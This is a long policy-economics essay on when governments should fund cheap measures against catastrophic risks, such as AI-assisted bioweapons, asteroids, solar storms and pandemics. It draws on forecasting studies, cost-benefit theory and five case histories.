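The institute then asked participants to imagine that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk in that world at 1.25%, and at 0.4% if governments and companies adopted two kinds of safeguard:

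- AI companies would keep the weights of frontier models (the numbers that make up a trained model) private and block jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals.
- Major economies would require DNA companies to screen both orders and customers.

Together the safeguards remove 0.85 percentage points, about two thirds of the risk. If each epidemic killed only 100,000 people, that would save an average of 850 lives a year worldwide. If deaths were spread evenly across the world's population, about 34 of those lives would be American, worth about $480 million a year at the current American value of a statistical life. Larger epidemics would raise the figure, perhaps greatly. But the estimate covers the whole package, so the benefit can't all be attributed to screening. The package also may not be cheap, because a ban on publishing the weights of frontier models would be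 very costly for companies that rely on publishing them.

A later experiment tested one assumption behind such forecasts, that LLMs help beginners in the laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit group, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use LLMs from summer 2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared the outcome with the predictions of 77 forecasters. The median forecaster expected 27% of the LLM group to complete the three main tasks, but 5.2% did. Virologists made the least accurate predictions. In the internet-only group 6.6% succeeded, and the trial found no significant benefit from LLMs. Later models may help more.

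After seeing it, forecasters lowered their median estimate of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Even the 0.3% is surprisingly low, because experts in the earlier study had put the risk at 1.5% if AI passed the virology test, and AI had passed it before the second survey began. The two groups contained different people and the questions differed slightly, but the mismatch suggests that what people say they would believe under some condition is a poor guide to what they believe once it is met. The 0.4% estimate with safeguards is also conditional, so it is useful as evidence that specialists expect screening and AI safeguards to reduce the risk, but much less reliable as a measure of how much.

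### Acting on forecasts that disagree

At first, a quarter of the forecasters in that second survey put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more. Officials who receive forecasts this far apart can start by working out whether the disagreement affects their decision.

The measure in the earlier example would remove 1% of the yearly risk of a disaster that would kill a million people. At $14.2 million a life, it is worth $142 million a year if the yearly risk is 0.1%, and $1.42 billion if the risk is 1%. Officials should buy it at $10 million a year and refuse it at $2 billion, whichever forecast is right. At $500 million, the decision depends on which forecast is right, because the measure breaks even at a risk of 0.35%.

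Whether the measure passes can then depend on how officials combine the forecasts. The ordinary average of 0.1% and 1% is 0.55%, so the measure passes. The geometric mean, which averages forecasts by their ratios rather than their differences, is 0.32%, so the measure fails. The ordinary average is the right one for calculating expected benefits if officials think each forecaster is equally likely to be correct, but it lets one very high forecast outweigh many low ones. The median avoids this by ignoring how high the highest forecasts are, but those forecasts can account for most of the expected harm.

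Officials can also pay for better evidence. After forecasters saw the result of Active Site's trial and one another's answers, their estimates of outbreak risk moved much closer together. But the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

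Officials often get forecasts without numbers. *How should policymakers use forecasting* (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026) describes a June 2026 panel at which Tetlock said that prominent experts have little incentive to give numbers, and that a phrase such as "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%. An official who hears only the phrase can't tell whether a measure breaks even. Kayyem, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, said at the same panel that officials spend most of their time on dangers that are both likely and serious.

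Even very large disagreements between forecasts may not affect whether a cheap measure is worth funding. If there is a 0.001% chance that AI kills a tenth of all Americans by 2030, each American faces a one-in-a-million risk of death. Removing that risk would be worth $14.20 a person, or $4.7 billion nationwide. The table applies this calculation, without discounting, to the forecasts for 2030. The forecasts made in 2022 cover a longer period than those made in 2026, so the comparison is rough.

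| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 | Chance | Value of removing the whole risk | Share a $10 million measure must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores, 2022 | 0.001% | $4.7 billion | 1 in 470 |
| All superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | $47 billion | 1 in 4,700 |
| Experts in 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | $375 billion | 1 in 37,000 |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | $1.6 trillion | 1 in 160,000 |
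| Experts in 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | $4.7 trillion | 1 in 470,000 |

The highest forecast is a thousand times the lowest, but a $10 million measure that removes 1% of the risk is worth its cost under all of them. Officials still need a reason to believe that it removes that much. Participants in the tournament seem to have reasoned similarly. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the threats, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share, although the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2100. One sceptic in the 2023 project wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy.

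## When declining a cheap measure is reasonable

Disagreement among forecasters is rarely enough reason for a government to decline a cheap measure, but economists have offered some other serious reasons.

### Measures that pass alone and fail together

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis evaluates one project at a time, and Martin and Pindyck show how this can go wrong when projects are large. They measure the benefit of removing a catastrophe as the largest share of consumption people would give up forever to be rid of it. The cost is the share they would actually have to give up. They then convert both into units of well-being, *B* for the benefit and *K* for the cost. The conversion depends on risk aversion, which here means how much more a dollar matters to people who have less. Halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to them at a risk aversion of 2, and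 sixteen times as valuable at 4.

In these units, benefits add but costs multiply. The best set of projects is the one with the highest value of

(1 + the sum of all *B*) ÷ (the product of all (1 + *K*)).

Suppose two projects each have a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.8. One project alone scores 2 ÷ 1.8 = 1.11, which beats the score of 1 for doing nothing. Both together score 3 ÷ 3.24 = 0.93, so buying both is worse than buying neither. At a risk aversion of 2, each project is worth 50% of consumption and costs 44%. Paying for one leaves people with 56% of what they had, and paying for both leaves them with 31%.

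The best set of projects can also exclude the one that would be best on its own. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, society should remove the largest of three catastrophes if it can remove only one, but the best plan overall is to remove the two smaller ones and leave the largest. They also give rough numbers for seven real threats, including a very deadly virus, nuclear terrorism and floods. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but at a risk aversion of 2, only five are worth doing when all seven are considered together. The American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015) points out that the method requires a list of all possible disasters, which may be prohibitively difficult to compile.

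When every measure is cheap, the effect almost disappears. The "small" projects in Martin and Pindyck's paper each cost 1.5% of consumption and bring a benefit of 2%. At a risk aversion of 2, society should stop after 17 of them. If each project cost $10 million a year in a $28 trillion economy, with the same ratio of benefit to cost, then by the same formula society should stop after about 700,000 projects.

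Large projects can still affect whether a cheap one is worth funding. Once a government has removed one catastrophe, the next project's ratio of benefit to cost must exceed 1 plus the first project's benefit. This threshold is the same for a $10 million measure as for a huge one. A government that had bought the five projects above should require about $1.45 of benefit per dollar from any further measure. At a risk aversion of 4, where the best set contains four projects, it should require about $4.80. The European estimate for DNA screening, about 6 to 1, exceeds both thresholds, while the British estimate of 3.5 to 1 exceeds only the lower one.

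However, only a government that has paid for the large protections can give this reason. If it has left the large risks in place, cheap measures are worth more, because the disasters they prevent would hit people whom a larger one may already have made much poorer. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, people would give up 33% of their consumption to avoid a disaster that would halve it later. If a second such disaster were also coming, they would give up 40% to avoid the first.

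### When danger makes people impatient

People who may not be alive next year have a reason to spend their money now. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) applies this to human extinction. In its model, a selfish person multiplies next year's well-being by (1 − *m*)(1 − *M*), where *m* is the person's own yearly chance of dying and *M* is the yearly chance of extinction. Someone who cares just as much about their descendants, in a family of constant size, multiplies it by 1 − *M* alone, because children replace the people who die unless humanity goes extinct. In the model, people who come to think extinction is more likely therefore discount the future more, which makes long-term investments look worse to them, including investments in preventing extinction.

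Adding the risk of a global catastrophe to the discount rate changes a government's calculations only slightly. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* notes that the usual discount rates, from 3% to 8%, are far higher than the yearly probability of such a catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley derived a risk of 1.85% per decade from Ord's estimates, which would add about 0.2 percentage points to the yearly rate. At a starting rate of 3%, a benefit of $142 million in ten years would then be worth $104 million today instead of $106 million.

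A higher risk also gives a measure more to prevent. Suppose people discount by 3% a year for other reasons, and well-being stays constant until extinction. The whole future is then worth about 1 ÷ (0.03 + *M*) years of present well-being, where *M* is the yearly risk of extinction. That is 31 years if the risk is 0.2%, and 20 years if it is 2%. A measure that removes 1% of this year's risk prevents ten times as much risk at 2% as at 0.2%, and is worth more than six times as much, even though the future is worth less. The paradox does hold for a measure that cuts the risk by a fixed amount, such as 0.001 percentage points, because its value is about a third lower at the higher risk.

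Growiec and Prettner argue that the risk of extinction makes people impatient, but they don't defend inaction. They make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk, and they want institutions that take a longer view. Their argument also doesn't fully explain past neglect, because they say that governments behave as if the risk were about zero, and a risk that people ignore can't make them impatient. The effect may matter more if more people come to believe in the danger.

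### Tiny chances of enormous losses

A government might accept every step of a cost-benefit calculation and still distrust the result, because a large enough loss can make almost any precaution look worthwhile. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) gives the mathematical version of this problem, called the "dismal theorem".

The theorem starts from the fact that analysts have limited data. They have to estimate how widely outcomes vary, so they must allow for the chance that the variation is larger than it looks. This produces a "fat tail", in which the probability of a disaster falls slowly as its size increases. If analysts knew the variation exactly, they might find that this probability falls very quickly. An extra dollar also becomes more and more valuable as people approach having nothing.

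With a risk aversion of 2, a dollar becomes four times as valuable each time consumption halves. If each further halving is a tenth as likely as the one before, it adds only 40% as much to the expected value of a saved dollar, and the total is finite. If each further halving is half as likely, it adds twice as much as the one before, and the total is infinite, so society should be willing to pay almost anything for protection.

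Weitzman avoided an infinite expected benefit from protection by assuming a minimum level of consumption, below which civilisation ends. That level depends on how much society values its own survival. If the value is 100 times yearly consumption, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, about 0.1%. Nobody knows the right value, and the expected benefit of protection grows without limit as it rises, so the analyst's choice can determine the result. Weitzman took this as a reason for more caution about greenhouse gases, and objected to analysts who treat small, uncertain probabilities as zero.

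Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He developed the criticism in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) with the example of an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. Weitzman's assumptions about well-being imply that the world should pay however small the chance of a collision, even 1 in 10^1,000,000. This conclusion no longer follows if extinction is extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

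Nordhaus also examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He concluded that the largest falls were too rare for the theorem to apply unless risk aversion was at least 4, which he considered higher than economists normally observe. But Martin and Pindyck put the usual range at 2 to 5 or higher, so normal risk aversion may be close to that threshold or above it. Past recessions and wars are also weak evidence about events that could end civilisation.

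In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman accepted some of the earlier criticisms but said his basic ideas didn't depend on the particular mathematics. He added that Nordhaus's climate model used the same type of formula for well-being. If the formula is unreliable in extreme cases, the advice based on that model is in doubt too.

Nordhaus's most useful point for a government choosing among measures is that the theorem does not model policies. Even if the expected loss is infinite, a particular measure may not reduce it. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they would be irrelevant to which asteroid defences to buy.

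The standard American method avoids infinities by putting a finite value on each life, but a cheap measure can still pass its test because of a cut in risk too small for anyone to check. Nordhaus suggests a way around this in his discussion of earthquake building codes. Analysts can start with fairly common earthquakes, add rarer and larger ones, and see whether the best policy keeps changing. For DNA screening, they would start with pandemics on the scale of COVID-19. If a measure passes only when analysts include extinction, officials can reasonably ask for better evidence before they pay for it.

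### Costs that an estimate can miss

A cheap measure can raise many false alarms. Suppose one DNA order in a million comes from an attacker, and screening software catches that order but also flags 1% of the legitimate ones. Suppliers would investigate about 10,000 innocent customers for each attacker. At €100 per investigation, they would spend €1 million to find one person who might start a pandemic, which seems worthwhile. It would be much less so if every alarm closed a port, or if staff saw so many false alarms that they stopped checking properly. A government can measure the error rate in a trial before committing to the measure.

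A false sense of security can do more damage, because it can make a measure harmful overall. If a measure removes 10% of a risk, and people then relax other precautions so that the remaining risk rises by more than 11%, they are in more danger than before. According to the American Economic Association, there is some evidence from financial markets that people take new risks when old ones fall. This objection is stronger for visible measures than for obscure ones. Few laboratories will become careless because a DNA supplier checks its customers, but a legislature might pass a screening law and consider its work on pandemics finished.

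Opponents may also see a light rule as the first step towards a heavy one. If a $10 million reporting duty has a 10% chance of leading to a licensing system that costs $1 billion more than it is worth, the duty has a further expected cost of $100 million. That would be a good reason to refuse if there were evidence for both the 10% and the $1 billion. Legislators would still have to vote for the licensing system, and they might conclude from the reports that they don't need it. They can also give the light rule an expiry date.

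Finally, cheap measures add up, though staff time is a tighter constraint than money. Five hundred measures at $10 million a year each would cost $5 billion, or less than 0.02% of American GDP. But if each measure took 200 hours of a company's time every year, the company would need about 50 full-time employees to carry out all 500, far more than a small DNA supplier could spare. Legislators have limited time too. This is a good reason to rank the measures and adopt the best ones first, but not to reject them all.

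### Waiting for better evidence

Delay is valuable when it brings information that could change the decision. Suppose a measure costs $10 million and has a 50% chance of working, and a study will show within a year whether it works. Waiting for the study saves $5 million on average, because half the time the government avoids wasting its money, but it also means a year without protection. If a working measure is worth $4 million a year, the average loss from waiting is $2 million, so the government should wait. If it is worth $142 million a year, the average loss is $71 million, and waiting is a bad mistake. A government saves less by waiting when the measure is cheaper.

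Waiting for information is also reasonable only if the information is coming. Years without a catastrophe provide little evidence about rare ones, so officials gain almost nothing by just letting time pass. They can learn more in a few weeks from an experiment such as Active Site's laboratory trial. Some measures, such as a duty to report AI failures, would produce evidence that nobody would otherwise have.

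Even useful evidence can come too late. Weitzman asked whether people could learn enough about extreme warming in time to correct course, given how slowly the climate responds to emissions. The same problem arises with any permanent mistake. Nobody can bring back the victims of a pandemic, or recall an AI model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. A government can repeal a screening rule and end most of its costs. Waiting makes more sense for a measure like a flood barrier, because the money can't be recovered if the barrier turns out to be in the wrong place.

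### Telling a sound refusal from neglect

Officials who decline a measure that passes their own cost-benefit test should be able to answer four questions:

1. What specific fact makes the measure a bad buy?
2. Is that fact important enough to cancel the estimated net benefit?
3. Do they reject other kinds of spending for the same reason?
4. If they are waiting for evidence, who is collecting it, and when will it arrive?

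If officials have no good answers, the refusal is neglect, even if the measure later turns out to be useless. The doubt that DNA screening would stop a capable attacker answers the first question. To answer the second, they would have to show that this doubt reduces the benefit by more than five sixths in the European estimate, or by more than 70% in the British one.

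## What governments did with five cheap measures

Governments rarely publish their reasons for declining a measure, so the evidence for neglect is mostly what they did after someone proposed one. Writers on catastrophic risk tend to use the same few examples. This section covers five, starting with the search for asteroids, which the United States has largely carried out.

### The search for asteroids

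An asteroid more than a kilometre wide could disrupt the global climate, and one 140 metres wide could destroy a city. To protect against impacts, astronomers catalogue asteroids. They photograph the sky repeatedly, pick out the objects that move, and calculate where each will be over the next century. If an asteroid were going to hit Earth, decades of warning would leave time to push it slightly off course.

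Morrison told Congress in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2002) that when he presented NASA's plan to search for asteroids in 1993, the search had very little support outside one House committee. In July 1994 fragments of a comet hit Jupiter with hundreds of times the energy of all the nuclear weapons on Earth. That same week, the committee voted to make NASA catalogue the large objects that cross Earth's path (Los Angeles Times, *Cosmic Collision Has Earthlings Looking Skyward*, 1994). An adviser at Los Alamos National Laboratory thought a network of small telescopes would cost about $10 million a year.

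Many scientists were sceptical. One astronomer worried more about "getting a bad can of Spam" than about an impact, and Morrison said his colleagues thought it crazy to spend public money on something that happens once in hundreds of thousands of years. Morrison estimated that an impact kills a quarter of humanity about once every 500,000 years, a yearly risk of 1 in 2 million for each person. At the current American value of a statistical life, removing that risk would be worth about $7 a year per American, or $2.3 billion in total. Even if the search had removed only a tenth of the risk, the benefit would have been more than 20 times the cost.

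The committee then led legislation in 1995 that directed NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth objects at least a kilometre wide, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* (2025). NASA met that target. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 discovered objects of that size and estimates that about 50 remain to be found.

NASA has done less well on its next goal. In 2005 Congress told it to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. NASA missed the deadline and had found about 45% by April 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). Many of these asteroids are too dark for telescopes on the ground to pick out easily, but an infrared telescope in space can detect their heat. In 2003 NASA's advisers estimated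 that a search with such a telescope would take seven years and cost $397 million, according to the astronomy news site Universe Today.

NASA did not commit to building such a telescope, NEO Surveyor, until November 2022. By then a lack of funds had forced it to revise the plan, which raised the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and delayed the launch from 2026 to 2028. NASA now plans to launch no earlier than September 2027. The survey should reach 90% after 10 to 12 years, almost two decades after the deadline. NASA has said it would take at least 30 years without the telescope.

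The case for this part of the search is weaker than for the original one, because astronomers have already found most of the largest asteroids. In *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization*, Stokes, Barbee and colleagues (2017) estimated for NASA that uncatalogued objects would cause an average of 180 casualties a year worldwide from 2023, and put the yearly harm at $757 million. They attributed 95% of the risk to rare impacts large enough to disrupt the global climate. The search systems they considered would cost between $750 million and $2 billion, and they concluded that the benefits well exceed the costs.

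Counting only American lives brings the benefits much closer to the cost. If all 180 casualties were deaths, spread evenly across the world, about seven would be American, and preventing them would be worth $102 million a year. Suppose a finished catalogue removed this whole risk for a century, starting in ten years. It would be worth about $2.4 billion today at a discount rate of 3%, but only $0.7 billion at 7%, less than half the cost of NEO Surveyor. Congress and NASA went ahead with a measure whose estimated benefits to Americans exceed its cost at only one of the government's two standard discount rates.

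The programme still has little money and very few staff. NASA had $41 million for finding and tracking asteroids in 2025, and the NASA Office of Inspector General found that the office in charge had one full-time civil servant. That office also ran the 2022 test in which a spacecraft hit a small asteroid, Dimorphos, and shortened its orbit by about 33 minutes. A European probe reached Dimorphos in November 2026 and photographed a crater as wide as the asteroid, according to the European Space Agency's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026). But no government keeps a spacecraft ready to deflect a real threat, as The Washington Times (2026) reported from a scientific meeting. Without one, a catalogue would be much less useful if an asteroid turned up with only a few years' warning.

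### Synthetic DNA

American policy on DNA screening has moved more slowly, although the estimated return is higher. The government issued voluntary guidance for suppliers in 2010 and revised it in 2023. A 2024 framework would have used federal research money to enforce screening. The policy that replaced it in November 2026 takes the same approach and will take full effect 17 years after the original guidance.

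The main proposal for covering buyers who receive no federal money is the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026, a bipartisan bill that would make suppliers screen orders and customers. California legislators proposed a similar state rule, AB 1864. Gammack welcomed it but warned that buyers could easily get around a patchwork of state laws. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the signers of the open letter asking Congress to act, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. If Congress does not pass the federal bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

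No organised group has led a campaign against the rule, and the serious objections are technical. AI can redesign a dangerous sequence so that it does the same harm but no longer resembles anything on a supplier's list, and a buyer can split a sequence into harmless-looking pieces. Gammack concludes that screening has to become both mandatory and technically better. A law requiring today's method would become less useful each year unless it let an agency update the standard. Hopkins adds the risk of regulatory capture, in which the companies under a rule come to control it.

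Other governments have moved at a similar pace. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024, the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025, and New Zealand has also taken steps. Hopkins thinks an American law could spread screening without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell to American customers. If so, estimates that count only the law's effects in America understate its value.

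### Power grids and solar storms

A solar storm begins when the Sun throws out a cloud of magnetised gas. If the cloud hits Earth, it disturbs the planet's magnetic field, and the changing field drives electric currents through long conductors such as power lines. When these currents reach transformers, they can overheat them and destabilise the voltage of the whole grid. In March 1989 a storm shut down Quebec's grid in about 90 seconds and left six million people without electricity for nine hours. One of the strongest storms on record struck in 1859, before power grids existed.

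Riley and Love estimated in 2017 that a storm like the one in 1859 has a 10% or 3% chance of occurring in any decade, depending on which statistical curve they fitted to the record of smaller storms. Estimates of the damage vary much more. Participants at a National Academies workshop in 2008 heard that such a storm could cost the United States $1 trillion to $2 trillion in the first year, because it would destroy hundreds of large transformers that take months or years to replace. NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, concluded in 2012 that a sudden loss of voltage was more likely than mass destruction of transformers. In that case, the result would be more like the 2003 blackout, which cost about $6 billion.

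These disagreements determine how much protection is worth buying. The high figures give an average loss of $20 billion a year (1% of $2 trillion). The low ones give $18 million a year (0.3% of $6 billion), about a thousandth as much. Suppose a device that blocks the current costs $500,000 per transformer. Fitting 1,000 transformers would cost $500 million, about 0.1% of what Americans spend on electricity in a year. That would be an excellent purchase under the high estimate. Under the low one, even devices that prevented every loss forever would be worth only about $600 million at a discount rate of 3%, and $260 million at 7%.

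American regulators took a middle course. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the interstate grid, gained the power to enforce reliability standards in 2005. In 2013 it ordered NERC to write one for solar storms, which utilities argued was premature. FERC approved operating procedures in 2014. In 2016 it approved a standard that requires grid operators to calculate how their equipment would cope with a once-in-a-century storm and to correct any serious weaknesses. Operators don't have to install blocking devices if they can fix the problem more cheaply. Critics outside the industry objected that the storm in the standard was too mild.

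The standard is a reasonable response to uncertainty about the physics, because it makes each operator find out whether it has a problem before paying for hardware. Its main fault is that it came 27 years after the Quebec blackout. In May 2024, the strongest geomagnetic storm in about two decades caused no major blackout. That is mildly reassuring, but the storm was much weaker than the one in 1859.

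### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors. In 2006 its members created a support unit of three people to organise meetings and collect countries' declarations about their laboratories. They added a fourth post in 2022 and extended the unit's mandate to 2027. Ord noted that the convention's budget of about $1.4 million a year was less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

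Shulman and Thornley take from Ord a proposal to fund the biological convention's office at $80 million a year. The American share would be around $18 million under the usual United Nations formula, so the proposal would break even for the United States if it saved between one and two American lives a year on average. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many it would save. The budget would roughly match that of the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, but the comparison is misleading because that body spends much of its money on inspectors who have a legal right to enter factories. The biological convention gives nobody that right, so a larger office would mostly arrange more meetings and help more countries with their paperwork.

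Governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have allowed inspections of laboratories, until the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials said that it would not catch countries that cheated and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. The first objection has some force, since a small laboratory can grow a dangerous pathogen with ordinary equipment and destroy the evidence quickly, but it is much less clear that this justified abandoning the talks. These objections also don't explain why the support unit is so small, because a few more staff to check declarations or help countries write laws against bioweapons would reveal no secrets.

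The convention's members decide by consensus, so one government can block a change that all the others want. In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations that the United States would lead an effort to use AI to help verify compliance. The next full review is due by the end of 2027.

### Early warning of pandemics

Infected people shed viral genetic material into sewage, often before they feel ill enough to see a doctor. Health agencies can test sewage for particular viruses, as they have done for polio for decades. They can also use metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and could reveal a virus that nobody was looking for. Targeted tests are cheap, but metagenomic sequencing costs far more because most of the material in sewage comes from bacteria, so finding a rare virus takes a great deal of sequencing.

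Before COVID-19, few governments monitored sewage for new respiratory diseases. After an Ebola outbreak, Britain had set up a network to spot emerging viruses, but it was no longer operating when the pandemic began. In its public register of national risks, the government had estimated that a new infectious disease might kill up to 100 people. Yet officials had simulated a severe influenza pandemic in 2016 and concluded that the country was unprepared.

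COVID-19 changed this within months. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, started a national wastewater programme in September 2020, and it grew to more than 1,000 sites. But England closed its programme in March 2022, and in 2025 the White House proposed cutting the American one from about $125 million a year to $25 million. The European Union, by contrast, revised its wastewater law in 2024 to require monitoring for several diseases, and its members have until July 2027 to put this into national law.

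Shulman and Thornley's programme includes a metagenomic network of this kind, the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which would cost $18.4 billion to build and $10.4 billion a year to run. The running cost exceeds the roughly $9 billion a year that Congress gives the CDC for its regular programmes, so the full network isn't a cheap measure. It may still be a good investment. If a pandemic like COVID-19 happens once a century, the average loss is $160 billion a year, and the network would pay for itself over a decade by preventing about 8% of that. The existing programme costs $125 million a year, so it would pay for itself by preventing less than a thousandth of the loss.

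Those savings depend on what officials do with a warning. In January 2020 they knew that a new coronavirus was spreading in China, and many governments still waited weeks to act. A network that detects an outbreak two weeks earlier helps little if nobody has agreed in advance how to use the time. Governments could also choose something between the two extremes, such as metagenomic sequencing at a few large airports and cities, which would provide part of the warning for a small part of the price.

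### Why the asteroid search went further

The asteroid search had several advantages, and comparing it with the other four measures helps to show which of them mattered.

NASA could do the work itself, and Congress knew which agency to hold responsible. Similarly, the power grid got binding rules once FERC had the authority to impose them. For DNA screening, no agency has had power over private suppliers, and the weapons convention needs the agreement of more than 180 governments.

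The search may have gone ahead because it required nobody outside the government to change what they did. It needed only money, which went to observatories and laboratories that had good reason to ask for more. The search also harmed no industry, but that seems less important, because DNA suppliers want a screening law and still don't have one, while utilities got a solar storm rule that they thought premature.

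The impact on Jupiter vividly showed people the danger just as the committee was ready to vote, but the plan already existed and the committee was already interested. COVID-19 was a far larger shock, and it led to targeted sewage tests but no national metagenomic network. A visible event seems to help most when an affordable plan is ready to adopt.

Finally, astronomers can estimate how many asteroids exist, so Congress could legally require NASA to find 90% of them and check whether it had. When NASA missed the 2020 deadline, Congress told it to prioritize the telescope and report every year until it reaches the target. No one can set a similar target for DNA screening, because nobody knows how many attackers it deters.

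A single success can't show which of these advantages was decisive, but comparing the two asteroid goals helps. NASA was in charge of both, neither harmed an industry, and both had a countable target. NASA achieved the 1995 goal with fairly cheap telescopes on the ground, while the 2005 goal needed a space telescope that cost over $1 billion and did not follow a shock like the Jupiter impact. The price therefore probably contributed to the delay, and the lack of a recent shock may have too. In February 2013, an 18-metre asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people, but NASA still took more than nine years to commit to the telescope.

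### The five cases compared

The figures in the table come from different years and countries, so they show rough scale and not a ranking.

| Measure | Cost | Estimated benefit | Main decisions | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid search | $10 million a year (1994 estimate); $1.6 billion for NEO Surveyor | Up to $757 million a year worldwide from completing the catalogue | US goals set in 1995 and 2005 | About 95% of the largest objects found, and under half of those above 140 metres; launch planned from September 2027 |
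| DNA screening | Just under €1 billion a year in the EU | About €6 for each €1 | US voluntary guidance in 2010; purchasing policy in 2026 | Duty for federal grantees from October 2027; no US law for other buyers |
| Grid protection | $500 million for 1,000 blocking devices (illustration) | Up to $18 million or $20 billion a year, depending on the damage expected | US standards approved in 2014 and 2016 | Operators must assess and correct weaknesses; no general duty to fit blocking devices |
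| Biological Weapons Convention | $80 million a year proposed; about $1.4 million spent | No reliable estimate | Inspections rejected in 2001; support unit created in 2006 | Four support posts and no inspectors |
| Pandemic monitoring | About $125 million a year for targeted tests; $12 billion a year for a metagenomic network | Part of a $160 billion average yearly loss | US wastewater programme started in 2020 | Targeted tests in use; no national metagenomic network |

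Governments adopted some version of the measure in four of the five cases, but they usually took decades or chose a weaker form than advocates wanted. The weapons convention is the closest to an outright refusal, and the government that rejected inspections gave a reason. Much of what people call neglect is therefore delay and partial adoption, which can still be harmful if the catastrophe comes first.

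The five cases can't show how often governments neglect cheap measures, because neglect is part of what made them famous. Suppose officials consider 100 good measures, adopt 80 and neglect 20. If writers discuss half of the neglected measures but one in 20 of the adopted ones, readers will hear about ten failures and four successes, and will conclude that governments neglect about 70% of such measures, when the true figure is 20%.

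Some measures that governments adopted quickly get less attention. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. After the attacks of 2001, the US government bought enough smallpox vaccine for the whole population. But measures that nobody proposed to a government don't appear in the record, so the true rate of missed protection could be higher than the rate among known proposals.

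A fair estimate would need a list made before anyone knew the outcomes. Researchers could take every recommendation that official commissions made in one year, remove those that failed a cost-benefit test, and check ten years later which ones governments had adopted. The assessment that Congress ordered in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 could supply some of the entries. Until someone does this, premise 2 is secure only in the modest form that governments sometimes decline or delay cheap protection that passes their own tests, but nobody knows whether they usually do.

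## How attention and votes affect prevention

A House committee voted for an asteroid search the week a comet hit Jupiter, and the CDC began national sewage testing only after COVID-19 had reached America. Both cases fit a familiar explanation for neglect. People give little attention to dangers they have never seen, and elected officials have little reason to give them more attention than voters do. Psychologists have tested parts of the claim about attention, political scientists have tested the claim about votes, and the evidence for both is somewhat weaker than the claims' popularity suggests.

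### Wiener's tragedy of the uncommons

In a tragedy of the commons, such as overfishing, everyone who uses a shared resource gains by taking a little more, and together they exhaust it. But fishing crews notice when catches shrink, and many communities have agreed on limits in time. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) describes a different problem, in which people mismanage a risk because the disaster is too rare for anyone to learn from it. Wiener had used the phrase in a 2005 review of Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe*, where he pointed out that markets and governments often respond well to rising prices and other signs of scarcity, but some catastrophes may strike without warning.

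Wiener gives three reasons why people neglect such risks:

- Unavailability: people judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind, and nobody can remember a global catastrophe.
- Mass numbing: people don't feel a million deaths as a thousand times worse than a thousand deaths.
- Weak deterrence: a catastrophe may leave nobody to punish those who caused or allowed it, and nobody to do the punishing.

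He argues that the best reason to act early is this inability to learn, rather than uncertainty about the risk. A government that is unsure about a new food additive can approve it, watch for harm and withdraw it. It can't do the same with an event that ends civilisation, because the first observation comes too late to use. The argument is weaker for threats that also occur on a smaller scale. Governments learned something about worse pandemics from COVID-19, and people can learn from near misses about accidents that haven't happened yet, if someone records them.

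Wiener also expects experts to worry more than the public about these risks, which reverses the usual pattern for dangers that people have seen. His prediction is hard to check because the public's estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on how the question is asked.

### Experiments on rare events and large death tolls

Yudkowsky (2008) describes a well-known demonstration of how memory affects judgement. More English words have R as their third letter than begin with R, but most people think the opposite because words that begin with R are easier to recall. He also describes a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues in which people greatly overestimated the number of deaths from rare causes.

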